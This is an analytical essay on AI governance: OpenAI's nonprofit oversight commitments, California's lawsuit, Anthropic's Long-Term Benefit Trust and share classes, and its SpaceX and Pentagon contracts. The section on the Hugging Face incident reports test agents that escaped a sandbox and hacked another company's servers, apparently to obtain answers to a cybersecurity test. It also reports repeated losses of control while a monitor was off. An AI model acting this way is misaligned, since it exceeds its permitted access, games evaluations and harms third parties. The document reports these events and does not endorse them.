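OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, meeting the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published around the first anniversary of the deal, accepts that the appointment satisfied the requirement but calls it the bare minimum and suspects it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The timing may well have been convenient for OpenAI, but Christiano's expertise is directly relevant to the committee's work, and a director who is not on OpenAI Group's board owes no duty to its shareholders.

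Critics have a stronger case about staffing. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and by September it still had no chief executive. When Musk's lawyers asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety."

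*OpenAI Report Card* goes too far in saying that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee. Paragraph 13 obliges OpenAI Group to provide what the Foundation reasonably requires, and doesn't mention the committee. If the Foundation has never asked for help, OpenAI Group may not have broken the agreement. OpenAI Group's employees may also be helping the committee without a public announcement, although the committee would then depend on staff of the company it is supposed to check. Either way, a few part-time directors can't follow the testing of every model themselves.

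OpenAI had not published its first annual report by early September 2026. The coalition asked OpenAI to disclose, among other things, how often its committee had delayed releases and how much money and staff the committee had. It is unclear whether OpenAI published a report by the anniversary in late October.

The missing information affects almost every judgement about compliance. Not For Private Gain rated 20 commitments and found OpenAI compliant with five, including the one on the committee's power to halt releases. It presumed compliance with another eight for which there was little or no public evidence. It rated three as potentially breached: the mission-only duty, the provision of resources, and the requirement that most of OpenAI Group's directors be independent. The last potential breach is partly a drafting problem, because OpenAI Group's own board decides who counts as independent.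 By the coalition's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

Both groups of critics were hostile from the start. Not For Private Gain still calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", and *OpenAI Report Card* says it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. Not For Private Gain's assessment is more reliable because it credits OpenAI for Kolter's testimony and distinguishes suspected breaches from missing evidence. *OpenAI Report Card* is sometimes careless. It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but by its own account the closures took place over about two years, and OpenAI decided to dissolve one of those teams in 2024.

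The two also disagree about the mission. The scorecard accuses OpenAI of removing safety from it, whereas the coalition rates the mission term as compliant. Paragraph 3 ties the mission to the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so dropping a word from a description of the mission elsewhere would not necessarily breach that paragraph.

OpenAI also had a mixed record on its own safety rules. It promises to review its Preparedness Framework, which sets risk thresholds for models, at least once a year. By September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months, and the framework still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. But OpenAI had paused some training and testing of Astra, a forthcoming model, after deciding that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee was involved in the pause.

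### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Around 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

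OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, although there had been earlier warnings. In late June, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop testing. They paused the tests after the agents crashed an internal server in early July, and resumed them three days later. A monitoring system that OpenAI had publicly described as important was not running on these tests.

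A right to halt releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also has authority over development, so it could have demanded safer testing, but only if someone had told it about the problem. The public doesn't know whether anyone did. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. The committee can use that role to require changes, but it is also helping to review a failure that happened under its own supervision.

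The incident is evidence that the memorandum's safeguards did not reach the people running the tests in time. It is weaker evidence, and not proof, that OpenAI's directors put profit first. Staff can misjudge a warning without any director having considered money, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed or reportedly had incidents in which their models entered other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's the most serious.

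### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. On 16 November, Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court, the court that the memorandum designates for disputes.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general law. It cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance statute, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The caption lists no claim for breach of the memorandum, and the introduction does not mention it. Bonta could still use the memorandum as evidence, for instance of what OpenAI had told the state about its safety oversight.

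In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, broke its internal policies, and misled the public by describing its tests as secure. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

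Bonta has good reasons to use general law here. The memorandum mostly covers who makes safety decisions and what they may consider, and it contains almost no standards for running a test. Paragraph 12 commits OpenAI to continue taking measures to reduce risks to "teens and others", but it doesn't specify which measures or how effective they must be. To prove a breach of paragraph 8, Bonta would have to show what the directors were thinking. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can concentrate on what OpenAI did and told the public. The general laws also let him sue OpenAI Group directly, whereas the Foundation is the only OpenAI entity named as a party to the memorandum.

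Bonta could therefore have brought much the same case against a developer that had never made a deal with him. The outcome would not establish whether the memorandum's safety terms are enforceable. The memorandum did not block his case, because paragraphs 23 and 28 preserve the state's rights in other cases. But it doesn't seem to have given him the information he needed. It guarantees meetings and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, though it doesn't expressly require OpenAI to report each loss of control or hand over internal records. A clause requiring OpenAI to report such incidents within a few days would have been more useful than another annual report.

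The lawsuit seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger total. Bonta is also asking for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, but the most important remedy for safety would be an order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

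OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Other labs' problems are relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but not to whether it misled people about its own tests, as alleged. The complaint contradicts Pusateri's account of how OpenAI dealt with Bonta's office, and the court may have to examine the subpoena responses to settle the dispute.

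Bonta repeated his still-unproven accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

Some critics want Bonta to renegotiate the memorandum as well. Earlier in 2026, Teri Olle, whose organisation belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, urged him in an Economic Security Project press release to "revisit his agreement" before OpenAI lists its shares. He can't rewrite it alone, and he gave up most of his leverage over the recapitalization when he agreed not to object. The listing, which OpenAI expects in 2027 or sooner, could restore some of that leverage. If OpenAI wanted to reduce the Foundation's rights to attract investors, it would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice, and he could ask for stronger safety terms or go to court.

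## Anthropic's investors and its stock market listing

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, wrote its own safety terms, whereas OpenAI accepted its terms because two attorneys general could have gone to court over its restructuring. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust with the right to elect most of the company's directors, and later investors accepted this arrangement when they bought shares. In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The shares gave buyers a claim on future profits but almost no say over who runs the company.

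### What the trustees control

The trust's power comes from a class of stock, Class T, that pays no dividends and carries no vote on ordinary matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, Class T lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

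The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, though one of the four needs further approval (Zinner, 2026, in *Anthropic After the IPO*). Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Like the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's, they can choose their own successors, which they do by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, so they act by choosing directors and giving advice. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Public officials obtained stricter terms from OpenAI than Anthropic wrote for itself. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand a halt directly, and its directors must consider only the mission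 when they decide safety questions, whereas Anthropic's directors, like those of any public benefit corporation, balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

Choosing the right directors is therefore most of the trustees' job, and they have not always filled their seats. The pseudonymous writer loops points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. When loops was writing in early October, the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one, though the trustees could have restored it by appointing someone.

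The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 also gave the trust a right to advance notice of some decisions, including a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. Like the 21 days' notice that OpenAI's Foundation owes California, the notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors before a deal closes.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic designed the trust so that stockholders with a large majority of the voting power could change it without the trustees' consent. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page that uses AI to check its entries against source documents, puts the threshold at 75% until November 2025 and 85% afterwards. The increase helped protect the trust by reducing the share of votes needed to block a change from just over 25% to just over 15%.

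According to Longterm Wiki, the 75% threshold was one of two routes, and the other required majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. If the second route was easier, the trust was less secure than the 75% figure suggested. The count also left out non-voting preferred stock, so investors without votes could not help dismantle the trust, but fewer people had to agree to do it.

In the September 2026 charter, loops found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. loops presumed that any override provision was now in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also implied that the trust had signed a voting agreement, which was not public either and might commit the trust to choosing directors in a certain way.

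Anthropic then rearranged the votes for the listing. It now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
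| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The single Class F share lets the founders decide almost everything that goes to a general vote, including who fills the three board seats outside the trust's control. Anthropic warns in the filing that ordinary shareholders' votes will usually not affect the result. Neither new share issues nor gifts dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company. If they all keep the pledge, they will own about 2% and still control the general vote.

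The founders' control ends if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's right to elect most of the board should outlast the founders' majority.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust after the listing. If this reading is right, insiders now hold a power that once required a very large majority of voting stockholders. That would explain why employees received a class of stock that pays nothing and votes only on limited matters.

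The same coalition defeated OpenAI's board in November 2023. Sam Altman and his staff had no legal power to reverse his dismissal, so they threatened to leave for Microsoft. At Anthropic, the founders and employees could apparently vote instead, and employees with valuable shares would again have money at stake. But employees might refuse to go along, especially if they joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

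The founders cannot easily rewrite the charter alone. Under Delaware law the board must first propose an amendment, and the three directors outside the trust's control would need support from at least one of the four directors the trust chooses. The trustees therefore have a strong reason to choose directors who will resist pressure.

The listing also made it easier to sue over the mission, because a group of stockholders now needs only $2 million worth of shares (about 24,100 at the offer price) instead of 2% of the company. Winning would still be difficult because courts defer heavily to directors.

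### What Amazon and Google received

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before the underwriters' extra shares diluted both slightly. All of this stock is Class N, so neither company can vote it on general matters, and neither has a right to any of the seven board seats. Google also had no board observer, according to court documents reported by The New York Times in March 2025.

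They gave up these rights at little financial cost. Much of Amazon's stake came from convertible notes, loans that turn into shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that the notes became 1.84 billion shares worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, including payments that depended on milestones. The shares from the notes alone were therefore worth more than four times that maximum.

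The voting restriction applies to the partners' shares only while the partners hold them. If Amazon sold its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares, which the buyer could vote. While the founders hold a majority, such a sale would only spread the other 49.9% of the votes among more people. After the founders lose that majority, a large sale by Amazon or Google could affect who elects the remaining three directors.

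Both companies also gained a very large customer. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, for example over when Anthropic can draw on financing. He adds that these rights do not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

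Some of this financing depended on milestones. AMD, another chip designer, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. An investor could use the same structure for a safety term, by making a payment depend on an independent test of the next model. AMD's milestones concerned the delivery of its own products, which a supplier would be expected to care about most.

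### Why competition authorities did not ask about safety

These partnerships drew the attention of regulators in America and Europe. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition and consumer protection agency, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received various combinations of equity, shares of revenue, and rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had committed to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services.

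The FTC's staff were worried about competition. A cloud company might restrict rivals' access to computing power and engineers, make it expensive for a developer to switch suppliers, or learn confidential information that its competitors could not get. The report was a study and imposed no conditions.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships but did not open a full investigation into any of them. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's deal fell outside its merger powers, because Anthropic's British turnover was too low and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. That November it decided that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained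 actual control.

None of these decisions depended on whether the models were safe. Under merger law, regulators examine whether a deal gives one company influence over another and whether customers will face higher prices, worse products or less choice as a result. A dangerous model can come from a company with many competitors, and competition may encourage a developer to release it sooner.

The reviews may have made investors less willing to ask for safety rights. A cloud company that can veto a release or send an observer to the board has more influence and is more likely to face an investigation. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI while regulators were investigating AI partnerships. Investors are more comfortable holding non-voting stock and signing a large supply contract, but this gives them commercial leverage with few formal ways to use it for safety. An authority could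 help by stating that a right to see safety test results is not, by itself, material influence.

### Funders who wanted a say

A few funders have invested in AI companies partly to make them safer. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. He could do little about Google's promise of a neutral board once Google owned DeepMind. In April 2023 the news site Semafor reported that Tallinn thought his strategy of investing in AI companies had failed. Anthropic's later record might be better evidence for the strategy. But its founders had planned to work on safety anyway, so it is hard to say what his money changed.

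Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made a more explicit bargain. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined the nonprofit's board. When announcing the grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. Both Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021.

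The seat gave Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's leader, a vote and access to information without going to court. Elon Musk donated slightly more money and later had to argue that his donations carried an unwritten condition. But one vote did not give Open Philanthropy control. OpenAI created its for-profit arm and signed its first deal with Microsoft while Karnofsky was a director. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021, voted to dismiss Altman two years later, and lost her seat when he returned.

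An investor's good intentions also do not pass to whoever buys its shares. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had funded AI safety work, once held about 8% of Anthropic. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate had to raise money for creditors and, according to Augment, sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million.

Most investors in Anthropic have had much less room to bargain than Tallinn did. In May 2026 the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. At that price, an investor who put in $1 billion would own about 0.1% of the company, and many others would gladly take its place. Demand was just as strong at the listing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the offering closed, gave an estimated price of $70 to $78 a share, and the company sold the shares for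 $83.

This helps explain why few investors have publicly asked for a safety covenant. A fund manager who insists on one may lose the chance to invest and have to explain the decision to clients. If the covenant works, most of the benefit goes to people outside the deal. Some investors may also assume that the trust has already dealt with the problem, or that a company founded by people worried about AI need not make further promises.

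The founders' new votes make later pressure even less likely to work. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the plan was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. It protects them equally from investors who want faster growth and those who want more caution. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A shareholder could propose that Anthropic slow down on its own, but would lose the vote if the founders disagreed.

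### The argument over the trust

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that arrangements like the trust do much for the public. Weiss applies two tests: the structure must change what the company does, and it must not lose so much capital and talent that society ends up worse off. Weiss thinks the best-known examples struggle to pass either test.

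Much of his case concerns informal power. Trustees or nonprofit directors may hold the formal votes, while investors, suppliers and founders control the money, computers and knowledge that the company cannot do without. Even someone who cares only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise collapse. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic is better protected in one respect. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the sale to its suppliers, so no single investor can threaten to cut off its money soon. It still depends on a handful of companies for chips and data centres.

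Weiss also argues that outsiders may be less tempted by profit than a founder but still fail to recognise a dangerous model, because they know less about the technology and depend on managers for information. The trust's membership lends this argument some support. In October its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, and the other trustees were the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The directors they had chosen included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

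The four trustees are capable, and some have managed serious risks in other fields, but none is known mainly for AI safety, which Anthropic's filing lists first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, was one of the trust's first members, but he left in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair. The trustees could answer this criticism by filling the vacant fifth seat with someone who can judge a safety test without relying on Anthropic's staff.

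Weiss also argues that a cap on profits, such as OpenAI once had, does little to restrain a technology company that invests mainly to gain customers or early access to new models. Anthropic has no cap, but its suppliers are investors of this kind, since they can earn money from its spending as well as from its shares. Weiss says that becoming a public benefit corporation also adds little, because directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion to spend money on safety. That is largely true of daily business, but the status matters more in a sale of control, where the *Drakes Landing* ruling lets directors reject the highest bid.

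Weiss's claim about cost does not fit Anthropic well. The company raised close to $120 billion in its offering and the accompanying private sale, from investors who knew that a trust would choose most of the board. But Weiss says only that most start-ups could not bear the cost, and Anthropic may be an exception because so many people want its shares. A less popular company might have to drop such a trust to attract money.

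Fried and Reiter worry that guardians will misuse their power, so they defend the right of a large majority of stockholders to remove them. A high threshold makes that right hard to abuse, since no single investor can use it and nearly all the stockholders must agree that something has gone wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the arrangement Anthropic had in 2025. It is less convincing if only the founders and employees can now remove the trustees, because the public shareholders would bear the losses without having that power.

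The trust's critics say that it has no real power if stockholders can abolish it whenever it does something they strongly dislike. Some feared that an activist investor would buy enough votes to reach the threshold, replace the management with people who put profit first, and sell the shares after the price rose. One proposed remedy was to count votes by the square root of each holding, so that a stockholder with 10,000 times as many shares as an employee would have only 100 times as many votes.

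The founders' majority makes that takeover very unlikely for now, and even without that majority, an 85% threshold would have given the trust substantial protection. The critics' more general point is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic has not publicly shown that the trustees could prevail against founders and employees determined to overrule them.

The public, which the trust is supposed to benefit, could not enforce the trust's purpose in such a dispute. The trust's agreement reportedly gives that right only to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. The trustees can at least object publicly. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), an assessment of its own progress that the company promises to repeat every year, ends with a commentary from the trust.

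## Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX and the Pentagon

Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no say over how the company behaves, but its suppliers and customers can stop doing business with it. In 2026, two of these relationships raised the question of who may set a safety condition. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, said that SpaceX could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, one of its customers, use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then excluded Claude from its systems as a national security risk.

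### Renting SpaceX's computers

In early 2026 Anthropic did not have enough computing power for its customers. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. SpaceX had spare computing power. It had absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, whose chatbot Grok had too few users to fill Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) cites analysts who thought SpaceX wanted a prominent AI customer before it listed its shares.

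According to a SpaceX listing document filed on 20 May and quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), gave the three-year total, but neither side was committed for nearly that long. A week after the filing, Musk called the deal a 180-day lease and said that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. SpaceX's final prospectus roughly matches his description, since it allowed termination on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

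The companies then enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's prospectus with the terms Anthropic disclosed when it filed for its own listing.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if neither side leaves early | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
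| When either side may first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 under one agreement, March 2027 under the other |
| Earliest exit | About early November 2026 | About early April and late May 2027 |

### Could Musk take the computers back?

*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), published the day after the announcement, quotes Musk's claim that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity." Neither company's published description of the contract includes this right, and Roytburg found that the press release doesn't either. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quote from the two companies' filings include the 90-day exit but don't mention harm.

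SpaceX did not file the agreements. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they were ordinary business contracts it did not have to publish. The right could therefore be in an unpublished clause. Alternatively, Musk may have been describing the ordinary exit in grander terms. In late May he said SpaceX might need the computers back if computing power became very scarce, which is a commercial reason unrelated to harm.

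Once the notice periods open, SpaceX won't need a harm clause, because it will be able to end the contract for any reason, including a belief that Anthropic's product is dangerous, without having to prove anything. SpaceX told the regulator that either party could use the exit "without adverse contractual consequences" and that it could easily find other uses for the capacity. If SpaceX relied on a harm clause, Anthropic could argue in court that its AI had not harmed humanity, and a judge would have to decide what the clause meant.

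A harm clause would mainly let SpaceX take the computers back sooner. Neither company can give notice yet in December 2026, so without the clause SpaceX has no known way to take them back before April 2027 unless Anthropic breaks the contract. Even once notice is allowed, the 90-day notice period is a long time to wait if a model is helping people carry out attacks.

Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm. Musk would have a conflict of interest, because he also owns a competing AI developer that could use the computers. His opinion of Anthropic has also changed quickly, from calling it evil to being "impressed" after a week of meetings with its senior staff. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that the wording mattered less than "who's running the provision", though he gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving for two years. A more credible clause would list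 specific events, such as a government laboratory finding that a model could help build a biological weapon, and let an independent expert decide within days whether one had occurred.

Ending the contract would be expensive for SpaceX. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. SpaceX could probably find another customer while chips are scarce, but perhaps not one able to pay as much. Losing the capacity would not shut Claude down, since Anthropic also rents computers from Google and Amazon. The contract gives SpaceX leverage, but as far as anyone outside the two companies knows, Anthropic made no safety commitment in it, such as a promise to test a model or delay a release.

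Willison called Musk's claim "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic", alluding to the label the Pentagon had given Anthropic two months earlier.

### The clause the Pentagon rejected

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It had relaxed its usual rules for national security customers but kept two covenants restricting how they could use Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), these prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." The first addressed a plausible use, since Claude could in principle identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack and launch a weapon.

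In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (formerly Secretary of Defense), ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced that he would exclude the company, and on 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk." On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

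The $200 million Pentagon contract was small for Anthropic. Roytburg cites an estimate that the company was on course for more than $40 billion in annual revenue, and at the rate in its October filing, it will pay SpaceX $200 million about every two days. The designation could cost Anthropic much more than the contract was worth, because the Pentagon can also stop its contractors from using a designated supplier in their work for the department.

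### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Much of the government's argument is about democratic authority. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, saying that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company." Voters can replace a president, and Congress can pass a law against autonomous weapons, but neither can dismiss Amodei. If every software supplier added its own rules, officers might have to check private contracts before using their own equipment. People who agree with Anthropic's two prohibitions might also dislike another supplier's, such as a ban on using its software to defend a particular ally.

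The government also worried about Claude's reliability. A manufacturer can't change how a missile flies after delivering it, but Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and decides what it will refuse to do. According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

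Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this created "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working." Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said that it had no remote "kill switch". But Anthropic would still control the training of the new versions of Claude that the Pentagon would need. A military can reasonably worry about this, just as Anthropic might reasonably worry about renting computers from a competitor.

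The first argument for Anthropic is that a seller may decide what it sells. Anthropic stated its prohibitions openly in a contract, and the Pentagon could still use other companies' software or its own for anything the law allowed. A developer also knows better than its customers how often its model makes mistakes, which matters a great deal if the model is choosing whom to kill.

A contract term allowing "any lawful use" also offers less protection than it seems to. American agencies have bought personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could combine such records on a scale that lawmakers did not foresee. Pentagon policy calls for human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change that policy on its own, whereas it would need the other party's agreement to change a contractual prohibition.

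Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. The government could reply that it objected to a company deciding what counted as surveillance or autonomy, since a disagreement over a borderline case might arise during an operation.

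The government has a good case for refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. It also has some reason to keep Claude out of contractors' systems that the military depends on. But it could have done this by specifying in new contracts which software it would accept, without applying a law against supply-chain threats to a company that had been open about its limits.

### Two designations and two rulings

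Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company challenged the designations in different courts. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law, before Judge Rita Lin in California. The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit.

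| | California designation | Washington designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 act |
| Early ruling | Lin blocked it on 26 March 2026 | The court refused to pause it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Lin set it aside on 27 August | The court upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for protected speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

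Lin ruled in August that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found no credible threat behind the designation and concluded that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration's negotiating position.

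The D.C. Circuit had already been less sympathetic in April, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reported. In September two of the three judges on its panel, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. The 2018 act defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation even if Anthropic meant well, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

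Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, the act was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." Her reading seems to fit the list better. On the majority's reading, an ordinary safety filter that blocked something the Pentagon wanted to do could make its developer a supply-chain risk.

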